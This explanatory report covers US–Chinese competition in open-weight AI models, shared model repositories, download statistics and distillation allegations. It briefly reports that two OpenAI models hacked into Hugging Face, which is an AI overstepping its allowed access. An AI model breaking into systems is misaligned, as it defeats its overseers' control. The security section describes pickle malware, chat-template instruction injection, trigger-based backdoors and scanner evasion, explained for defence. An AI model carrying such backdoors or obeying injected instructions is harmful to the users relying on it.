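# US–Chinese competition in AI models and the security of shared model repositories

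## What model repositories are and how they can be compromised

A model repository is a public website where people store and share AI models and related datasets and code. The largest is Hugging Face, an American company. Its main Chinese counterpart is ModelScope, which the technology group Alibaba helped to start. Programmers search these sites, download models and build on them, much as they do with free software. Since the summer of 2025, they have downloaded language models from China more often than American ones on Hugging Face. American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. American firms now build products on Chinese models they get from an American website, and there are proposals in both Washington and Beijing to restrict this flow of models.

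People who argue about whether downloading shared models is safe often mean different things. Some worry about who made the model, some that a stranger altered the file before it reached them, and others about what anyone could do with the model once they have it. A model may raise one of these concerns without raising the others. A file with an American lab's name on it may steal the passwords of whoever opens it, for example, while an unaltered file from a Chinese lab may be harmless.

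### Weights, and the files around them

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To continue a piece of text, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed pattern of multiplication and addition to produce a probability for every possible next word fragment. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the results are good. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V3, a well-known Chinese model, at 671 billion weights. Much of the security problem arises because nobody can read through such a list and work out what the model will do, as a programmer could with ordinary source code.

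An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 such models, calls "open-weight" the most precise term because it applies regardless of the licence or how little the developer discloses. "Open source" would imply more than access to the weights.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Customers send text to it and get text back, so the provider receives everything they write and can refuse a request, change the model overnight or close an account. Users can instead run an open-weight model on computers they control, which is called self-hosting, and then nothing they type goes to the developer. Many people use open-weight models through a service such as OpenRouter, in which case the text goes to whoever runs those servers. Once the developer has released the weights, it cannot take them back.

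A repository stores a model's weights in a folder with other files. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, and a tokenizer file determines how text is split into fragments. The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the exact sequence of fragments the model learned to expect, with markers for who is speaking. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that this program runs every time someone uses the model, before the user's words reach it. Some folders also contain code that the loading software runs to build the model, and datasets can come with their own scripts. Uploaders can fill in the model card, a page describing the model, as they like, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites research that found large differences in how they complete the sections on intended use, evaluation and limitations.

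### The life of a model file

Suppose a lab called Heron trains a model with 8 billion weights and uploads it as Heron-8B. (Models of 7 to 9 billion weights make up a third of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.) At two bytes per weight, the file is about 16 gigabytes. The account belongs to Heron, so a downloader knows who published the model, but may not know what went into it. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence.

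Heron-8B takes up 16 gigabytes, which is too much for many laptops, so a hobbyist with the account name quickpack downloads the model and compresses it. Quickpack uses the usual method, quantization, which rounds off the weights so that each is stored in four bits instead of sixteen. The compressed model is a little over 4 gigabytes and slightly less accurate. Quickpack packs it into a single GGUF file with the tokenizer and chat template, then uploads the file under their own account.

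Real labs routinely rely on people like quickpack. According to Fogel and colleagues, labs typically release only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed files that users run. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 repositories. One of these intermediaries, Unsloth, is a community account that publishes compressed builds and builds ready for further training. It is the third-largest source of derivatives (models made by altering an existing one), according to an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Anyone who runs quickpack's file has to trust quickpack as well as Heron, because quickpack could have changed the template or the weights and the file would still look normal.

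Next, a developer in another country takes quickpack's copy, trains it further on insurance letters, and uploads the result as claims-assistant-8b. Hugging Face has a base_model tag for recording a derivative's parent, and Lambert and Brand use it to trace which models people build on. But the tag is only a statement by the uploader, who may name Heron or quickpack, or leave it blank. The extra training has also changed the weights again, so whatever Heron reported about its model's accuracy or safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) may no longer hold.

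Finally, a software company downloads claims-assistant-8b, copies it to its own servers and sells it to insurers as ClearClaim. The public record of the model ends there. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment can count as just one download if the user never goes back to the public copy. Some licences are meant to keep the maker's name attached to a model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) records that Meta's licence for its Llama models includes attribution requirements, but these don't help a buyer whose supplier ignores them. An insurer who asks for ClearClaim's provenance (the record of who made it, from what, and who has altered it since) depends on the company's own notes, which may rely on a tag that a stranger filled in.

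### Hugging Face and ModelScope

Hugging Face, a New York company, hosted a little over 200,000 models in 2023, according to L-Squared's *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. It now hosts about 3 million. Its shareholders in 2023 included Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD, IBM and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to FW.MEDIA's *HUGGING FACE* (2026). Nvidia has since agreed to buy the whole company. Its announcement gives the price as $12.93 billion and lists more than 18 million users and 500,000 datasets. The dataset figure may be out of date, since theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* gives a figure of a million by August 2026. The sale has not closed. On December 4, 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported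 that it still needed clearance from regulators.

Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models "from every model builder", which appears to include Chinese ones, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) lists as an open question whether Nvidia will still steer developers toward its own products.

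Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. An attacker who could alter a few of those 200 would reach far more people than one who uploaded thousands of obscure files.

ModelScope opened in November 2022. Its *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) names Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, as the site's founders and describes the site as neutral and non-profit. The Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), however, treats it as a platform of Alibaba's cloud business. According to Alibaba Cloud figures in GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), the site had 25 million users and 170,000 models in March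 2026, up from 16 million and 70,000 nine months earlier. That would be more users than Hugging Face has, with a small fraction of the models, though the two companies may count users differently. Alibaba also makes Qwen, the most downloaded family of open models, and Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. If the sale goes through, each country's main repository will have a major publisher of models behind it.

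The two sites are not equally easy to reach from abroad. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that L-Squared found in 2023 that people in China could not open Hugging Face without a virtual private network, and that Hugging Face confirmed the Chinese government had blocked it, calling the block "regrettable". In the company's forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, users later reported losing access to hf.space, the address for applications that run on the site. Chinese labs still publish on Hugging Face, and developers in mainland China get its files through mirrors, which are copies of the site on other servers. The video translation program pyVideoTrans uses the mirror hf-mirror.com by default for this reason, though its makers warn that the mirror has become unstable.

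Developers outside China can use Chinese repositories. AI News' *Alibaba Cloud launches English version AI model hub* (2024) reported that Alibaba launched an English version of ModelScope for developers worldwide in June 2024. Some people still prefer to download Chinese files from Hugging Face, the American site, and volunteers copy them there. One volunteer, DjB314, copied 302 files of a text-recognition project from ModelScope to Hugging Face so that other services would not have to contact modelscope.cn (*RapidOCR model mirror*). Every mirror, in either direction, adds another party that the downloader has to trust.

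### Break-ins, malicious uploads and hidden behaviour

An attacker who breaks into the repository's own systems might copy private models, steal users' access keys, or replace a file published under a well-known name that users already trust. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, the German broadcaster DW reported.

A malicious upload takes less skill, because anyone can open an account. The attacker publishes a file meant to harm whoever downloads or runs it, often under a name that resembles a well-known lab's. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reviews research on these lookalike names and on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the loading program carries them out. An attacker can include instructions to download and start a password-stealing program,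 which run when the victim loads the model, even if they never ask it a question. An intermediary like quickpack could do subtler damage by editing the chat template so that it adds an instruction to the model's input whenever certain words appear.

The third danger is a genuine release with hidden behaviour. Here the publisher is who it claims to be and nobody has touched the file since, but the model contains a backdoor: behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in it and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. It might write good code for everybody except users who mention a certain company, and leave a security hole in theirs. The lab may have done this on purpose. It may also know nothing about it, if an outsider planted text in the data on which the lab trained the model. (A malicious upload can carry a backdoor too, so finding one does not settle who put it there.)

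A model that is exactly what its publisher describes can still be dangerous because of what it can do, such as finding security flaws in other people's software. Securing the repository does not solve this problem. Safeguards in the model offer limited protection, because a user who has the weights can remove them and upload the altered model for others. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced repositories of these altered models on Hugging Face and found that 38% derived from Chinese models, mostly Qwen. The paper attributes this to Qwen's wide use, not to any special interest in Chinese models. Two of the accounts that repackage such models treat Chinese and Western ones alike.

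### What the technical checks can catch

The simplest check is a file hash. A standard formula, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit number, and changing even one bit of the file in practice always gives a different number. A downloader computes the hash and compares it with the one the publisher announced. This works well for a mirror like DjB314's, whose files should match the originals on ModelScope byte for byte. It fails for quickpack's file, because compression changes the data and the hash can't match Heron's even if quickpack is honest. The check also depends on where the announced hash comes from. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not make the file benign, and an intruder who can swap a file on the platform may well be able to swap the hash displayed next to it.

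Safetensors, a safer file format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, avoids the pickle problem by storing only a short header and the raw numbers. It contains no instructions to execute, so loading the weights cannot start a program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) puts its adoption at only 6.6% of models. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts models rather than downloads, and half the models on the site are hardly ever downloaded. A larger problem is that safetensors protects only the weights file, not the chat template or any loading code in the same folder. GGUF files also bundle a template, and in 2024 a flaw in one popular program for running them let a template execute code on the user's machine. Fogel and colleagues explain that confining templates to a sandbox can prevent this, but a confined template can still change what the model reads.

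Platforms also scan uploads for malware. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* cites a research tool, MalHug, that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Those are small numbers compared with the millions of models available, but they include only what the tool could recognise. The same paper describes how malicious code can evade scanners that look for known patterns by waiting before it acts, checking what kind of machine it is on first, or changing its own form. Scanners on the major platforms mainly check for unsafe loading, as with pickle, and do little to check what a template means. The doctored templates that Fogel and colleagues built passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

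Model signing links a file's hash to its publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from whoever holds the secret key and has not changed since. If Heron keeps its secret key off the platform, an intruder at Hugging Face can replace Heron-8B but cannot sign the replacement as Heron. A downloader who checks the signature against Heron's real public key can detect that replacement, or a fake from a lookalike account. Compression breaks the signature as well as the hash. Quickpack can sign its compressed file, but that shows only that the file came from quickpack. To preserve the record of where a model came from, each party would have to sign what it made and identify the signed file it started from. Ordinary software has standards for this, such as SLSA, but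 Fogel and colleagues find no equivalent guarantee for the templates in open-weight models.

Even a complete chain of signatures would not remove a hidden backdoor from a model. Tanveer distinguishes between authenticating a model's source and establishing how it behaves in a particular deployment, and signing only authenticates the source. A lab that releases a backdoored model, knowingly or not, signs it with the same key as its other models, so finding the backdoor requires examining the model itself.

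## How Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most used open model

Few developers train a language model from scratch. Most adapt an existing open-weight family, and they tend to choose one that already has tools and derivatives made by others. In 2023 they usually chose a model from the French company Mistral. In 2024 they usually chose Llama, from the American company Meta, and during 2025 Alibaba's Qwen took Llama's place.

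### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Mistral owed its early lead to two models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Lambert and Brand found that 57% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in December 2023 were based on a Mistral model. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August.

Lambert and Brand date the turn toward Qwen to September 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen 2.5. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 open-weight models in that family. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which put the best Chinese open model ahead of the best American one on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

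Alibaba released Qwen 3 and Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Despite the new release, Llama's share of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on the hosting service OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January to zero by August. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote on July 30 that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese labs, and listed at least eight models that Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had released since July 11. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads that September, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476 million.

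### How Lambert and Brand counted

Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. They count only models that produce text, which leaves out image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare documents. In March 2025, American models had 177 million downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models moved ahead in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

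The size of that lead is less certain than the fact that China is ahead. Hugging Face supplied the monthly figures up to July 10, 2025, and Lambert and Brand removed implausible spikes from them. From August 2025 they added daily totals that they had collected themselves and not filtered. China was 23 million downloads ahead at the start of that August, so almost all of its later lead of 428 million comes from the unfiltered data. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes spikes of 10 million downloads or more for a single small Qwen model, though it notes that every developer's figures have spikes.

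Qwen's share of new derivatives, a second measure, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and compressed copies like quickpack's, but some spam remained, which they blame for a jump in June 2024. The 69% may also slightly overstate Qwen's popularity, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. In the preceding months, Qwen's share was at least 40% and growing slowly, while Llama and Google's Gemma each held about 10%.

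*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order in a broader study of 851,000 models, which account for 97.6% of Hugging Face downloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI had been losing share since 2022, at first mostly to volunteers and community groups and only later to Chinese companies. Among popular new models, Chinese ones received 44.2% of downloads and American ones 27.9%, according to The Decoder's article on the study, *China wins the open model race*. The Chinese lead in Lambert and Brand's data is therefore unlikely to result from their selection of models. However, both studies rely on Hugging Face's download counter, so an error in it would affect both.

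In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported this as a six-month figure and compared it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, the 3 billion is a cumulative total that includes platforms other than Hugging Face, such as ModelScope. The Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026. On that basis, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads, nearly five times Google's total and nine times Meta's.

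Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site in its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 added each day. The count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article on the autumn report. That is about what the summer's pace would have produced, so Qwen was still growing steadily late in the year.

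### What a download measures

Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, such as the configuration file, so that a model stored in many pieces is not counted many times. The total therefore doesn't show how many people downloaded a model or how many complete copies they took. It also includes requests that only ask for a file's details, so a program that checks whether its saved copy is current can add a download without fetching anything.

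Suppose a bank downloads Heron-8B, the imaginary model from the previous section, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer three million customers. This adds one to Heron-8B's download count. A student writes a small program and sets up an automatic test that runs every night on an empty rented machine, downloading Heron-8B each time. After a year, the test has added 365 downloads, though nobody has used the program. If the bank then switches to another model, its one download stays in Heron-8B's total.

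Tests of this kind favour small models, which take few resources to load. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Among models on Hugging Face whose size is known, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese financial news article on the summer report.

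Qwen's lead is largest among these small models. In February 2026 six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Among larger models the picture changes. Lambert and Brand's list of the most downloaded model in each size class, as of May 23, 2026, has an American model at the top of four classes out of seven:

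| Billions of weights | Most downloaded model | Developer | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 108 |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Alibaba | 206.8 |
| 7–9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 152.4 |
| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 68.3 |
| 50–100 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Meta | 21.6 |
| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 37.8 |
| Over 250 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 24.8 |

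The two Llama models date from 2024 and have had a long time to accumulate downloads. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models came out only in August 2025. To compare models of different ages and sizes, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

One measure of adoption divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the downloads that the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. A score of 1 means the model is keeping pace with the tenth-ranked one. Among American models, the larger gpt-oss model scored 19.19 after a week and 20.31 after six months, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 16.96 after a week but fell to 10.96 by day 60. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 never reached 1.

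Lambert and Brand read these scores as a sign that American models remain popular. However, the two American successes are in a size class with few heavily downloaded models. The tenth most downloaded model between 100 and 250 billion weights has only 3.5 million downloads. Chinese labs can have such launches too, as Zhipu's GLM-5, in the largest class, scored 20.21 after a month. Still, the scores make it hard to argue that developers have turned away from American models as such, since they downloaded a strong one in large numbers when OpenAI offered it.

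### Traffic and scientific papers

OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring use, because they count tokens, the word fragments that models process. Chinese models' share of the open-model traffic there rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. But Qwen did not lead. DeepSeek had 31.1%, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model it had released only the month before. OpenRouter reported only each month's ten most used open models, so its figures may understate the use of a family like Qwen, whose users are spread over many versions. The figures also leave out companies that host models themselves.

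Scientific papers record what people did with a model after downloading it. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of models and trained a classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin then separated papers that used one model family from those that used several, because a comparison of ten models gives little evidence of which one the researchers would choose for their own work.

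Among papers that used only one model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Qwen's share reached 22%. Llama's peaked at 12% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%, and Mistral's was 0.8%. Qwen, Llama and Mistral rank in the same order by downloads. GPT, a mostly closed American family, was still the most common choice, but download counts leave it out.

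Much of Qwen's rise came from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 a paper using only one model family had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model if it had an author at a Chinese institution. If it had no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023, and it was twice as likely (18.5%) to use a non-Chinese open-weight model. These estimates are limited because Dunivin could find a country for the first or last author of only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

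Jin and colleagues found less of a national divide, with American and Chinese researchers engaging with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. But American patents hardly mention these models, though researchers at American companies write about them in papers and firms such as Airbnb build products on them. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and worries about scrutiny keep the names out of patents. If they are right, public records understate how much American business relies on Chinese models.

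### Why Chinese models took the lead

A wide range of sizes helps any model family, since a developer can test an idea on a laptop and later move to a larger model that works the same way. Alibaba offers this range, but many of its Chinese rivals do not; Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu mostly release very large models. Permissive licences also help, and 钛媒体's news item *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* reports that more than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights have fairly permissive ones that allow commercial use. But Lambert and Brand also credit Llama 3's success in 2024 to its licence and range of sizes, so these factors help to explain why Qwen did well, but not why an American company failed to keep the lead.

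Price helps explain the shift away from closed American models, but it does little to explain the move from Llama to Qwen, because both are free to download. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both scored 47 on the same index of benchmarks in January 2026, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. That gap gives customers a reason to switch, which fits GPT's decline in Dunivin's papers.

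American companies' release decisions probably matter more. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that every model at the top of one widely used capability index since 2023 has been American, but the leading American models are closed, while nearly all the leading Chinese ones are open. Luong says the American labs have commercial reasons for keeping their models closed, since they spend heavily on training and protect the results as trade secrets. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original open model from an American developer had fewer than 130 billion weights. The largest Chinese one in each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. Most of the American open models above 100 billion weights in that period were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻. Developers who wanted to download the most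 capable open model had mostly Chinese ones to choose from.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says American labs are "building in silos" while Chinese labs build on each other's published work. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face CEO* that this view suits a company whose business is hosting open models. Still, techniques do spread between labs. Luong notes that DeepSeek's R1 popularised building large models that use only part of their weights for each token, an approach that is now standard at leading labs.

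American limits on chip exports may have pushed Chinese labs toward releasing open models. A lab that is short of chips can train a good model and still lack the machines to serve it to customers worldwide. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion (another estimate for China is $98 billion). Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adopted it out of necessity.

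Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this pressure on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted forks, the copies programmers make to work on a project. Around major American policy moves, such as new export controls, weekly forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. Jin and colleagues treat this as an association. Chinese labs were also releasing notable models in the same years, and a popular release can set off a burst of copying.

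The Chinese government has encouraged open source since before the chip controls began. A 2015 strategy called for open, collaborative innovation, the five-year plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source communities, and an "AI Plus" policy in 2025 called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Luong adds that Beijing subsidises access to models and that some provinces have offered to cut data centres' power bills by up to half. This support helps Chinese companies afford to give models away, but it doesn't give programmers in other countries a reason to download them. The United States had also endorsed open-source AI before it tightened the chip controls.

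The two loops in Luong's title describe how the lead might sustain itself. In the digital loop, wide adoption brings improvements, which bring more adoption. In the physical loop, cheap models spread through Chinese factories and robots, and data from those machines help train better models. Luong argues that chip controls address only the digital loop. That loop is weaker than it sounds, because companies that self-host Qwen send Alibaba no data. Alibaba gets back only what outsiders publish, such as derivatives, tools and research. Jin and colleagues found that this can be substantial. At every model size they examined, the best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the official release on standard tests, with the biggest gains among small models.

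### The distillation allegations

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of building their models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies acknowledge that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is common and often legitimate, but they object to its scale in this case and to how the companies got access. They say that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development.

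American AI companies do not sell to customers in China, so according to the agencies the Chinese labs used "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. The labs also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. Among other things, they wanted the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. The agencies advise American companies to watch for such traffic, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

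The advisory names the models it says each company copied. It says that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. But the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot only list models and skills, with no account records, traffic logs or samples of copied text that an outsider could check. Intelligence agencies often withhold such material to protect their sources, so its absence does not refute the charge, but readers have to take much of the charge on trust.

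Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, the first model on the list, came out. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out only after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, in which case the mid-2025 end date is wrong. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download.

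DeepSeek had already denied part of the accusation. Its researchers told reviewers, in correspondence published alongside the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Their denial did not address the advisory's broader claims about Claude, Gemini and later Chinese models.

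Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.03% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max, by Luong's figures. Even that small a share could matter, because developers use distilled material mainly at the end of training, when a fairly small number of good examples can change how a model reasons or writes code. The agencies say that the Chinese companies wanted it for this stage. The token counts and lists of models don't show how much worse the companies' models would have been without it.

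The dates weaken distillation as an explanation for Qwen's rise. The advisory specifically accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025. By then Qwen had already passed Llama in downloads, and developers had been moving to it since Qwen 2.5 a year earlier. Distillation may have improved later Qwen models, and may have mattered more to DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose reputations rest on a few very capable models. It also cannot explain why the Chinese companies gave their models away, since a lab can distil a rival's model and keep the result closed.

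## Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor: American products built on Chinese models

Download counts don't show what companies do with a model after they download it, and few companies describe this. Three American companies have explained it to Congress. On April 29, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the holiday-rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In July they wrote to the food-delivery company DoorDash. All three companies gave the committees documents and briefed committee staff.

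The House Committee on Homeland Security published the findings on November 20 in a 50-page joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so readers cannot infer from these cases how common such use is. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the first 20 or so pages of the report contain no allegation that any of the three broke a law.

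### Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen and described the model as "fast and cheap", according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on a service provider's servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

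Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny quotes an Airbnb estimate of how long replacing the model would take. Airbnb would have to repeat its customisation on another model, but it presumably still has the support records it used the first time. It could also run both models on the same cases before switching.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved 25 Chinese model families and made what it called "non-trivial" use of them, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, the last of which is presumably DoorDash's. DoorDash pays for the computing and has paid no Chinese developer, so it must run the models itself or through another company.

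The count of 25 families alone doesn't distinguish a brief trial from a system that DoorDash uses every day. To meet the company's definition, the families need only have cost $5,000 each, or $125,000 in total. But $5,000 buys a lot of work from a cheap model. At Kimi K2.5's January 2026 price of $1.20 per million tokens, it would pay for about 4 billion tokens, or 2 million customer conversations of 2,000 tokens each. DoorDash's own costs per token may be quite different.

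DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Quick switching is plausible because the programs that run open models tend to accept requests in the same format. Moonshot AI's page for its newer model, Kimi K3, gives instructions for two such programs, and both use the format of OpenAI's service. A developer can then switch models by changing an address and a model name, but still has to check that the answers are good enough. Switching takes longer if the company has trained the model on its own data, or if other software depends on the exact form of the model's answers.

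In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledge that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always neglect security to save money up front. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. DoorDash's estimate suggests that switching would be cheap in most cases, though the replacement might cost more to run.

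After the report came out, Airbnb declined to comment to the broadcaster CNBC, and DoorDash, Cursor and Cursor's owner SpaceX did not reply, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). Their defence therefore comes mostly from what they told the committees and what their executives had said earlier.

### How a developer found Kimi inside Cursor

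Anysphere sells Composer 2, its flagship programming model, under its own name, and the launch post did not mention Kimi. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer called Fynn then posted on X that Cursor's responses contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5. If Cursor had changed that identifier, outsiders would have had much less evidence of the model's origin.

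Cursor confirmed the discovery. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised that future announcements would be clearer about provenance. Moonshot defended Cursor, saying the company had used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which runs open models for customers. Airbnb and DoorDash, by contrast, had no agreement with any Chinese developer.

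The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them at a time. Cursor compared possible base models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming, whether they could keep track of changing information, and how efficiently they would run. Kimi K2.5 did best overall. Cursor first trained it further on a large collection of material, mostly code. The model then attempted programming tasks in close imitations of real Cursor sessions, and training reinforced whatever had led to good solutions. Cursor also tested part of its method on a smaller Chinese model, Qwen, which customers could not have detected from the finished product.

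Robinson's figure measures effort, not how much of Kimi's behaviour remained after Cursor's training. That training could adjust every weight, but it started from the weights Moonshot had trained. Behaviour that rarely came up in the programming tasks could have remained largely unchanged.

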